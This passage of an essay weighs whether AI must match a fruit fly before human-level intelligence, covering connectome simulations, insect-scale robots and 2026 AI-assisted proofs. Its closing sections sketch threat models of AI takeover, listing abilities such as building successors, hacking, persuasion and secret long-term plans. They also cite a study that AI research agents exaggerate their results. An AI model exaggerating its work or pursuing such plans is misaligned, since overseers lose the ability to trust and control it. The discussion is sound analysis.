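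Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes two other demonstrations. In Alex Wormuth's version of Doom, a shooting game, each picture on the screen stimulates sensory neurons, and software converts the network's activity into game controls. When the player's character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, imitating the punishment signals that teach a real fly. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

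No neuron in a fly controls firing a gun or making Mario jump, so the programmer has to decide which brain activity will press which button. A different choice would give the same activity a different effect in the game, so if the character does something sensible, the programmer's choice may be the reason.

Mineault looked at the demonstrations' code where he could find it and concluded that most of them lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music, had trained heavily on one track and could not play others. Its maker said it made little use of what it saw. A program can score well on a single track by memorising when to swing.

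Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own connections by backpropagation. Mineault thought this made the connectome "beside the point". He still welcomed the public's interest and expected some real science to come out of it.

The hobby project in *Fly Rig Anatomy* comes closer to a full loop between brain and body. A webcam provides its vision, and activity in the simulated motor neurons drives a small walking machine. A motion sensor on the machine sends signals to the neurons that a fly uses for balance, and its motor speeds go to the neurons that sense leg position. The Doom and Mario projects have no such feedback. However, the hobby project's program reduces the activity of the leg neurons to one speed for each side, so the machine's mechanism produces most of the walking motion.

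### Control outside the brain

A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026, suggests that the nerve cord is a serious omission. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* traces connections from sensory neurons to the neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs. The team estimated how strongly each neuron influences the others by simulating how signals spread through the wiring.

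They found that the strongest influence on a body part usually comes from sensory neurons in the same part. For example, sensory neurons in the throat have the greatest influence on the throat's motor neurons. Long-distance neurons link these local loops into groups for activities such as walking, feeding or escaping. The brain regions involved in learning and navigation have only weak connections to the loops. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurobiologist Rachel Wilson, a member of the team, compares these regions to supervisors and finds it something of a mystery how they have such a large effect on behaviour.

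If this is right, Eon had some justification for having the brain model send only simple commands, but it also replaced a large part of the fly's control system, the local loops that carry out such commands, with other software. FlyGM has the opposite problem. Its map covers only the brain, so it makes brain neurons control individual joints, which the nerve cord largely does in a real fly.

These findings come from anatomy and a simplified simulation of how signals spread. Biologists still have to test the loops in living flies. Signals in the roundworm do not always follow its wiring diagram, and the same may be true in the fly.

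In Washington in November 2026, researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented a model that includes the fly's nerve cord. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports that the team connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, activity in a group of descending neurons resembled activity in living flies making similar movements. Activating the same simulated neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn.

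This is a harder test than lifelike walking, because a controller can produce the right steps with the wrong neurons, as the sphinx does, but is much less likely to match recordings from particular neurons by accident. The model still relies on machine learning, so it would be useful to know whether a scrambled nerve cord would also match the recordings after the same training.

### What would count as a real success

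Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed ways to test claims about brain emulation. Four requirements would rule out the main alternative explanations for a walking fly:

1. **Intact wiring.** The model should include the brain and the nerve cord, with each sensor and muscle connected to the same neurons as in a real fly. Its neurons should get their properties from measurements, with no trained network between them and the muscles.
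2. **No training on the target behaviour.** If the goal is walking, nobody should adjust the model until it walks. Modellers could fit it to recordings of single neurons, or to a different behaviour, and then see whether walking appears.
3. **Tasks that nobody prepared it for.** For example, an insect that loses a leg changes how it coordinates the others. A simulated fly should do the same when researchers remove one of its legs, without any new training.
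4. **Worse results with scrambled wiring.** Researchers should repeat the test with shuffled connections and tune each shuffled version as carefully as the original. Some versions should keep the connections between regions and shuffle only the details, to find out whether those details matter.

FlyGM meets much of the fourth requirement but fails the second, because the team trained it to walk. Eon's brain model did not learn from walking flies, but the controllers that move its legs did, and the model has no nerve cord. Andregg says the company plans to scan a brain and body together, which would help with the first requirement. Researchers would still have to measure the neurons' electrical properties in experiments on living flies.

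## Robots compared with insects

No simulated fly yet meets all four requirements, but a machine could match a fly's behaviour without reproducing any part of its brain. Roboticists have tried to build such machines since the 1980s, when Rodney Brooks made matching insects the first goal of his research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### Brooks's argument from evolution

Brooks set out his reasons in a 1991 essay, "Intelligence without Representation". By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago, so 87% of the history of life had passed before insects appeared. Brooks inferred that sensing and moving well enough to survive is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can do that. He wanted researchers to build complete artificial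 insects before they worked on human abilities.

If Brooks was right, Dyson chose a sensible milestone. But anyone who built an artificial fly would already have solved most of the hard problems, so human-level machines might follow soon afterwards. The lack of an artificial fly is therefore less reassuring than Dyson supposed.

The time evolution took to produce an ability is also a poor measure of how hard that ability is to engineer. Evolution was not directed toward producing insects, and many single-celled organisms have thrived without changing much. Animals have communicated for hundreds of millions of years, yet engineers quickly built computers that exchange information far faster than any animal.

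### How Genghis walked

Most robots of the time built an internal model of their surroundings and planned each movement before making it, which was slow. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through many simple circuits. In such a robot, he wrote, "the state of the world determines the action of the Creature" (quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review named after his essay).

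*A Robot that Walks* (Brooks, 1989) describes the controller of a six-legged robot known as Genghis. The robot weighed about a kilogram and had four simple processors and roughly a kilobyte of working memory. Its controller was a network of 57 small machines, each with a few states, timers and stored numbers, which sent one another short messages up to 25 times a second. A newly added machine could block an older one's messages or replace them with its own, so Brooks could add abilities in layers without changing the layers below.

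In the first layer, two machines for each leg held it in position, so the robot stood up. A few more made it walk:

1. A timing machine sends a trigger to one or more legs.
2. A machine on each triggered leg lifts it.
3. Another machine detects that the leg is up and swings it forward.
4. A machine shared by all six legs adds up their angles, counting forward as positive, and moves the legs on the ground backwards until the total is zero.
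5. A machine that lowers any raised leg puts it down again.

If one of Genghis's legs swung forward by 25°, for example, the other five each pushed back by 5°, which moved the body forward. This version needed only 32 machines. When the timing machine triggered three legs at once, Genghis walked with the gait that insects often use.

| Later layer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Force balancing | A leg gives way if it presses too hard on an obstacle |
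| Leg lifting | A leg that meets resistance rises higher on its next step |
| Whiskers | The front legs rise higher before they hit an obstacle |
| Pitch stabilisation | The legs stop giving way when the body tilts steeply |
| Prowling | The robot walks only when it detects something warm moving nearby |
| Steering | The robot turns towards the movement |

With all the layers running, Genghis could follow a slowly walking person. On a test course with an obstacle 5 cm high, force balancing reduced the variation in the robot's forward and backward tilt by 35%, and pitch stabilisation brought the reduction to 47%.

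Genghis's network of 57 machines is an algorithm in Turing's sense, because each machine follows exact rules. The fly's method of learning a smell is an algorithm in the same sense. Genghis seems to fit Dyson's remark that nature builds intelligent systems without an algorithm because none of the machines contains instructions for following a person.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) lists three limits of this approach from a standard AI textbook. Such robots fail when they need to combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways, they are hard to give new tasks, and their designers struggle to understand them once many machines interact. Most commercial robots therefore use fast reactions at the lowest level and planning above it. Flies also do more than react, since they remember smells and keep track of their heading.

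### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could already play draughts and do intelligence tests as well as adults, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old was hard, if not impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution. Animals have been improving their senses and movements for perhaps a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and only seems difficult because we are bad at it.

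The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its robots on everyday tasks that an outside roboticist had proposed, such as turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The company's report, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), gives an average success rate of 52%. The company had first trained its model on many other robot tasks, and then needed less than nine hours of new data for most of the proposed ones. A model without the earlier robot training failed at every task.

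The company blames a shortage of data. The web is full of worked mathematics, but people don't usually write down how hard to press a sponge. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) disagrees, because robots trained on over a million recorded movements still fail at things a seven-year-old does easily. It attributes the difference to the organisation of the nervous system. However, if each recording lasts 30 seconds, a million of them come to about 8,300 hours, and a seven-year-old has been awake for more than 30,000, so the child may have had more practice.

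The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers leave out tasks they find uninteresting, such as judging the brightness of a picture, which is easy for both people and computers, or predicting hit songs, which is hard for both. The remaining tasks are mostly easy for one and hard for the other. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012.

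Narayanan's criticism is a reason not to use the paradox to forecast what machines will do next. But even if the paradox holds only for some tasks, it weakens Dyson's argument, because a machine could then reason better than people while moving worse than a fly. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further, arguing that a system can be intelligent without any physical intuition. It adds that a system could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier.

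### Flying robots the size of insects

Very small flying robots are difficult to build because their parts do not all shrink equally well. *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle* explains that electric motors become very inefficient in machines weighing less than a gram. Engineers often replace them with materials that bend under high voltage, but the robot then has to carry the electronics that produce that voltage. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) reports a similar problem even in a robot with a 60 cm wingspan. Its wings could be made smaller, but its motors, circuit board and battery could not be shrunk to match.

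Robots powered through a wire avoid much of this problem. *Acrobatics at the insect-scale*, by Kim, Hsiao and colleagues, describes one that weighs 750 milligrams and can hover for about 1,000 seconds. MIT News reports that this is more than 100 times longer than earlier robots of this kind could.

In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) then taught a similar robot to turn and brake sharply. They wrote a planning program that simulates the next few seconds of flight, allows for gusts and errors, and calculates the best forces for the wings to produce. The program was too slow to use in flight, so they trained a small neural network to imitate its decisions. The network uses the robot's position, speed and orientation to produce new commands 1,000 times a second.

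The robot reached almost 2 metres a second and did ten somersaults in 11 seconds, although its power wire became tangled round it twice. A fruit fly dodging a threat can tilt by 45° in 40 milliseconds. The robot tilted by up to 50° and had a similar thrust-to-weight ratio. Kevin Chen, a member of the team, says in MIT News' *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot* that the robot's speed, acceleration and pitching angle are comparable to those of insects.

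But unlike a fly's wings, its wings cannot turn its body to face a new direction. A 95-milligram robot in *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026) can do this, but gusts and the pull of its power wire easily disturb it.

The acrobatic robot also relied on six cameras around the room and an external computer. But it needed very little computation. Its network had 128 units in each of its two inner layers, and the robot still flew stably with only eight, although its position error more than doubled.

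The group has since put the sensors and computer on board. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot that senses its rotation, acceleration, height and speed over the ground. A 7-milligram chip uses these readings to estimate the robot's position and adjusts the wings 480 times a second. The robot hovered for 10 seconds with a sideways error of about 2 cm, and flew back and forth between two points 30 cm apart.

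The main thing the robot lacks is an onboard power source. Its artificial muscles use 2.04 watts and its electronics at most 0.12 watts. Zewe (2026) confirmed in November, in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*, that the electricity still comes from outside. Another robot, described in *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system*, carries a battery that accounts for 350 of the robot's 984 milligrams and keeps it in the air for just over four minutes.

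Small lithium batteries store roughly 500 joules per gram, while sugar contains about 16,000. A fly can also refuel by landing on a piece of fruit. Engineers are making faster progress on durability than on energy storage. *Built to Take a Hit* (Owens, 2026) describes a butterfly-sized robot with a soft actuator and flexible wings that recovers after colliding with something or being crushed.

### Racing drones and robots that find their way home

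Larger drones have room for better sensors and computers. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift learned to race by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then flew a real course using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

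Swift weighed about 870 grams, nearly a million times as much as a fruit fly. It was also trained for one course and given the locations of the gates in advance, whereas a fly can cross a kitchen it has never seen. The races show that computers can control very fast flight but do not test whether a drone can choose where to go.

Insects are also good at finding their way home. If an ant walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, home is 5 metres away in a straight line. The ant can go directly there if it keeps a running total of its movements, which is called path integration. In 2019 Julien Dupeyroux and colleagues in Marseille presented AntBot, a six-legged robot weighing 2.3 kilograms that does the same. It takes its direction from the polarisation of light in the sky, as desert ants do, and measures distance partly by counting its steps. Its error can be as small as 0.7% of the distance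 travelled, or about 10 cm after 14 metres.

Such errors grow with distance, so ants and bees also remember what places look like. Tom van Dijk and colleagues at Delft gave a 56-gram drone a similar memory in 2024. On the way out, it stores heavily compressed panoramic pictures, spaced as far apart as its path integration allows. On the way back, it flies towards the place where it took the last picture, corrects its position by comparing the picture with what it sees, and then heads for the place where it took the previous one. With a drift of 5%, a drone would be 5 metres off after 100 metres without pictures, but only half a metre off if it could correct its position every 10 metres. The real drone retraced routes of up to 100 metres and stored less than 20 bytes per metre, or under 2 kilobytes for a whole route.

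A desert ant weighs about 10 milligrams and can return from much further away. But these robots show that finding the way home does not require a detailed map or much memory.

### Smell, courtship and learning from a few trials

A fly finds rotting fruit by flying upwind when it smells the fruit and from side to side when it loses the scent. A short program can steer a drone the same way, but artificial smell sensors are slower and less sensitive than an insect's antennae. In 2020 Melanie Anderson and colleagues at the University of Washington solved this by attaching a living hawkmoth antenna to a palm-sized drone, which then found the source of a scent by itself.

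Roboticists have little reason to build a machine that courts. In the closest experiment, in 2014, Sweta Agrawal and colleagues made the robot the target of courtship. They used a fly-sized robotic dummy to find out what attracts male fruit flies, and the males chased it for longer if it carried female pheromones. A robot could copy a male's movements and song, but it would also have to recognise a suitable female and respond to her behaviour, and it could not produce offspring.

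Flies can learn to avoid a smell after one training session with electric shocks, and honeybees can learn that a scent means sugar after one to three rewards. Physical Intelligence's robots needed hours of examples for each new task. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks are very different and both the insects and the robots were prepared beforehand. In his 1989 paper, Brooks described evolution as a very long-term form of learning that prepares an animal to learn particular things. Physical Intelligence's earlier training has a similar role, and without it nine hours of examples were not enough. A fair comparison would give a bee and a machine the same task and account for each one's preparation.

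It is easy to program a machine to learn from one trial. The machine can store the reading from its smell sensor when something bad happens, and avoid smells that give the same reading in future. The hard part is deciding which other smells are similar enough to avoid. The model of the mushroom body does this for simple smells, so a computer can match this part of a fly's learning. Learning which features matter in an unfamiliar situation is much harder.

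### Fruit-fly level, task by task

A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, uses a few tenths of a milliwatt in flight, and has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. The table compares its abilities with those of the closest machines:

| Task | Closest machine | Mass, power and computing | Is the behaviour at fly level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable flight | Hsiao and colleagues' 2026 robot, and larger drones | 1.29 g; 2.2 W by wire; 7 mg chip | Yes for larger drones; the small robot flies only briefly |
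| Escape | Hsiao and colleagues' 2025 robot | 750 mg; external power, cameras and computer | The manoeuvre nearly is, but the robot does not detect threats |
| Landing | Hsiao and colleagues' 2026 robot | 1.29 g; 2 W by wire; external computer | Partly, because a person chose the landing place |
| Finding food by smell | Drone with a moth's antenna | Palm-sized; battery; small onboard computer | Partly, with a sensor taken from an insect |
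| Courtship | None | None | No |
| Learning from a few trials | Model of the mushroom body | No body; ordinary computer | Yes for simple smells, but not in general |
| Surviving unaided for days | Robot vacuum cleaner | A few kilograms; battery and charger; onboard computer | No, because people supply its power and repair it |

No machine that performs any of these tasks is as small as a fly and uses as little energy, and none of the robots copies a fly's brain. Robots have therefore reached "fruit-fly level" only in the sense that they match a fly's behaviour by some method, and only for some tasks.

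### Bad bodies or bad programs?

A robot can fail because its body is inadequate or because its program is. Only a failure of the program could be evidence that intelligence is not an algorithm. A flat battery, for example, is irrelevant to that question.

Engineers can sometimes tell whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its program by replacing part of it with something living. For example, a simple program could find the scent once the drone had a moth's antenna as its sensor, so the sensor had been the main obstacle.

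The 1.29-gram robot's best-known flight is an example of the opposite replacement, because a person used a joystick to steer the robot round obstacles and land it on a sunflower. The robot's body was therefore good enough for the task, but it lacked a program to do the person's job. This gap may not be large, since Hsiao and colleagues estimate that the program would need to make only one or two decisions a second. The flight controller uses a quarter of one of the chip's two cores, so they think the same chip could run both. They have not yet shown this, and the robot would also need a camera to recognise a flower.

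The robots' failures at everyday tasks are harder to blame on their bodies. Physical Intelligence's grippers did have a hardware problem, since they were too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. But the robots also often failed at tasks they sometimes completed. Their bodies were capable of those tasks, so the programs caused the failures. Even so, success about half the time is evidence that programs can do these tasks.

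A defender of Dyson could answer that a fly does everything in the table with one brain, while each machine does only one or two things. This gap is in software as well as hardware. A fly that is hungry, thirsty and in danger has to decide what to do first, and the decision changes with its circumstances. Brooks's layers were meant to handle such conflicts, but they became difficult to design as more were added.

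Engineers could test this with current batteries. They could fit a drone of any size with the best available sensors and leave it in an unfamiliar garden for a week, where it would have to find charging points, avoid people and animals, and shelter from the rain. If a person could keep the same drone going by remote control but no program could, the remaining problem would be in the software. That result would not show whether such a program is impossible or just hasn't been written yet.

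## AI that proves theorems without first matching an insect

In 2026, AI systems on digital computers proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, although no machine can yet look after itself in a garden for a week, as a fly can. If machines had to match insects before they could match people, original mathematics should still be far beyond them. The proofs let us test that premise on something broader than chess and arithmetic.

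### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. For x = 1 trillion, the formula gives 37,607,950,281 and the true count is 37,607,912,018, so the error is 38,263. If Riemann was right, the error for any x above a few thousand is never more than about √x × ln x / 25, which is about 1.1 million for a trillion. Computers can check this limit for particular values of x, but no number of such checks can prove that it always holds.

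Riemann stated his conjecture in terms of the zeta function. The function's zeros, the inputs for which it equals 0, determine how large the errors are. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had told Claude, the company's AI model, to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but an unreleased version raised the known minimum fraction of zeros that obey the hypothesis. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis and that human experts had managed to work through the proof.

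On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

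The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. The library's statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
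4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages.

Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Gödel's theorem, which limits what any one consistent program can prove, did not prevent this proof.

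MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered Claude's work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. The proof is therefore not evidence that Claude would have succeeded without a mathematician. But mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis without Claude for 167 years, and Alpöge says that Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end of their work.

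### Quantum fields and many-dimensional shapes

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory came a few weeks earlier. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts that the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first theory of this kind in 1954. The "pure" quantum version describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used such theories for decades without a proof that they make mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's proof solves half of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

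A committee of five outside experts reviewed the work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem it proves is the one announced. OpenAI's first version of the theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on. Lanier had made a similar complaint about translation programs, whose makers hid the programs' reliance on human translators.

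OpenAI's solutions to two optimisation problems followed on 24 November. Both concern linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. Suppose a bakery wants to maximise its profit from bread and cakes with limited flour and oven time. If we plot the possible plans on a graph, they fill a polygon, and one of its corners is a best plan. With more products, the polygon becomes a flat-faced solid in many dimensions. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, finds the best corner by moving along the edges from each corner to a better one.

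The method can be fast only if there is always a short path between corners. A cube has 6 faces and 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are 6 − 3 = 3 edges apart. In 100 dimensions, a cube has 200 faces and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ corners, but no two corners are more than 100 edges apart. The mathematician Warren Hirsch guessed that the distance between two corners never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape that exceeds this limit by about 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was a weaker claim, that the longest distance between corners grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of faces and dimensions.

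In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls that he posed this problem in 2010 to Polymath, a series of projects in which mathematicians work on a problem together online. He posed another, the sunflower conjecture, in 2015. OpenAI's release resolved both, disproving the first and proving the second.

The computer scientist Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no version of the simplex method that visits only exact corners can be fast in every case. She expects little practical effect, because working programs use tricks such as shifting the limits slightly, and she and her colleagues had already shown that this makes the method fast. According to an AI model she consulted, the smallest counterexample has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros.

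The other solution is a new algorithm for linear programming. Mathematicians have known since 1979 how to solve linear programs efficiently, but the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. Some problems don't have this dependence. Finding the largest of 1,000 numbers, for example, takes 999 comparisons however long the numbers are. OpenAI's algorithm solves linear programs efficiently in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the length of the numbers, which researchers had sought to do for decades.

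These results include a theorem about primes, the construction of a physical theory, a counterexample and an algorithm, so it is hard to dismiss them all as one trick. The systems also make mistakes in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October collection of 722 papers included Lean code for only about 45% of them, and that OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error.

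### What the best systems still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 136 sets of four similar questions, and the team put each question to each model several times.

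The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people, tested on one question from each set, got 90.8% right. When the models had to answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of the sets. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated in particular questions. Questions about what is in a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

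The exam exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks, because the team kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. It also kept a set only if at least three out of four people had answered its original question correctly. The team didn't give anyone the same question more than once, so we can't tell how consistent people would be. But the weakness in vision is probably real. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

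Driverless cars have trouble with unusual situations. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A car can therefore be safer than a person overall and still mishandle a roadblock that a human driver would recognise.

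AI systems are also weak at AI research, which matters more for superintelligence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a different test, in which six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of ability, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

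These results describe abilities that are still changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### One success in a thousand tries

A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscounts mugs seems less strange given what each task requires. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and a checker can discard any number of wrong ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 99.996% chance of producing at least one correct proof. But a driver has to avoid serious mistakes every time. A driver with a 99% chance of handling each dangerous situation correctly has only a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a mistake.

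Real attempts are not independent, since a system that lacks the necessary idea may fail a thousand times in the same way. But the calculation shows how a machine can be excellent at mathematics even if most of its attempts are wrong. Driving is different, because a machine that is nearly always right can still be dangerous on the road. A fly's escape is more like driving, since a fly that dodged only 99 of every 100 swats would not live long where people often swat at it.

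Lean can check a proposed step immediately and at little cost, whereas testing a new training method requires experiments that are slow, expensive and sometimes misleading. This difference in feedback may also help explain why AI has done better at mathematics than at inventing training methods.

### Why engineers need not follow evolution's order

Every ancestor of ours had to survive and reproduce, so evolution could produce abstract thought only in animals that already sensed and moved well. A computer doesn't have to find food or avoid predators, because a company pays for its electricity and guards the building.

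Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks that set out proofs line by line. People had to evolve before they could write these books, but a machine can learn from them without repeating that history. There is no comparable record of physical skills, and Physical Intelligence blames this shortage for its robots' failures.

Some tasks that are hard for a brain are easy for a computer. At five minutes a page, a person would need more than ten years of full-time work to read Alpöge's 250,000 pages, while a program checked the Lean version in under half an hour. But engineers still struggle to reproduce some things that animals do easily. A fly grows its own sensors and muscles from rotten fruit, while a robot of similar size still needs a wire to supply its power.

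Joscha Bach's comparison with aircraft illustrates why AI need not match an insect before it proves theorems. Insects flew long before birds did, and neither could carry a person. Engineers built aircraft for hundreds of passengers when they still could not build a free-flying machine as small as a fly. They used a fixed wing for lift and a propeller or jet for thrust, whereas a bird's flapping wings provide both. These aircraft are much faster than any bird, but they cannot perch on a branch, find their own fuel or reproduce.

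The analogy fails in several ways. Speed and load are easy to measure, and the same laws of aerodynamics apply to sparrows and airliners. We have no comparable measure or theory of intelligence, so nobody can calculate how capable a given design will become. Language models also depend heavily on what people have written, whereas aircraft design did not depend on billions of records of birds. The new proofs show that this dependence does not limit the models to repeating what people already knew, at least in mathematics. Finally, an airliner's inability to perch does not affect its passengers, but a gap in a machine's understanding could spoil its performance at many tasks that seem unrelated, as when a car that drives well does not understand why the police have blocked the road.

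### The missing premises in Dyson's argument

Dyson needed a premise, such as that machines must match insects before they match people, to connect the lack of an artificial fly with the prospect of superintelligence. That premise is false for original mathematics. Its supporters can no longer easily say that computers have beaten people only at narrow skills such as chess, because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes programs and answers questions on almost any subject.

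They could still say that reaching human level means doing everything people do. No machine does, so AI might still have to match an insect before it matches people at everything. But superintelligence, as Bostrom and others use the word, concerns cognitive work, and a machine could far exceed us at that even if it couldn't wash a greasy pan. It is harder to dismiss the narrower premise that machines may not become reliable at vision, open-ended research or unusual situations until they learn, as flies do, by acting in a world that reacts to them. The results of 2026 do not settle whether this is true.

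The claim that intelligence can come only from copying a brain has less support. AI systems have proved theorems without using a connectome, and engineers train language models like Claude by backpropagation, which is not how brains learn.

The new proofs also count against the strong reading of Dyson's claim that intelligence is not an algorithm. A digital computer produces Claude's suggestions by multiplying and adding numbers according to exact rules, so they come from an algorithm.

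The remaining possibility was that progress would stay slow because it had been slow so far. On 10 August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge announced the proof 102 days later. A machine's failure at a task one summer is therefore poor evidence that it will still fail at the end of the year, though machine vision and robotics may not improve as quickly.

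### Capable, dangerous or like a brain

Williams asks in the subtitle of his article whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof is clearly evidence of capability, but whether a capable system is dangerous also depends on what it is trying to do, what it has access to, and whether people can check its work and stop it. The Lean community did not have to trust Claude, because its members checked an inert copy of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code that might have been in the original.

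Most work has no such checker. On whether AI can automate AI research, Owen and Bye write in their subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A system that does mediocre research and exaggerates its results may cause more trouble than a brilliant one whose every step we can verify, especially if a company relies on the mediocre system to test the safety of others.

Whether these systems think as brains do is a separate question. The unreadable proof and the miscounted mugs suggest that their methods are quite unlike ours. But a machine that breaks into a bank does the same damage whether or not it thinks like a human burglar. A perfect emulation of a fruit fly would be harmless, even though it would think just as a fly does.

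### Which abilities a disaster would require

The outcomes people fear range from criminals using AI in an attack to a machine that takes control from humanity. They draw on different abilities, and most of these abilities don't require the machine to have a body:

| Ability | Possible use in a disaster | What it needs besides a computer |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Building more capable successors | More chips and electricity |
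| Other research | Designing a weapon | A laboratory and people or robots to work in it |
| Software | Breaking into other computers | An internet connection |
| Persuasion | Getting people to give up money, secrets or labour | A way to send messages |
| Planning | Combining the other abilities over months | Time and few serious mistakes |
| Physical work | Running power stations and factories without people | Very capable robots |

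Attacking software is like mathematics in that an attacker can try a thousand possible weaknesses, needs only one to work, and can tell at once whether it did. A long secret plan is more like driving, because a single mistake can give it away. The unreliability that Kelly and colleagues measured is therefore more reassuring about a hidden takeover than about hacking. But a system that notices and corrects its mistakes can complete a long plan without being perfect at every step.

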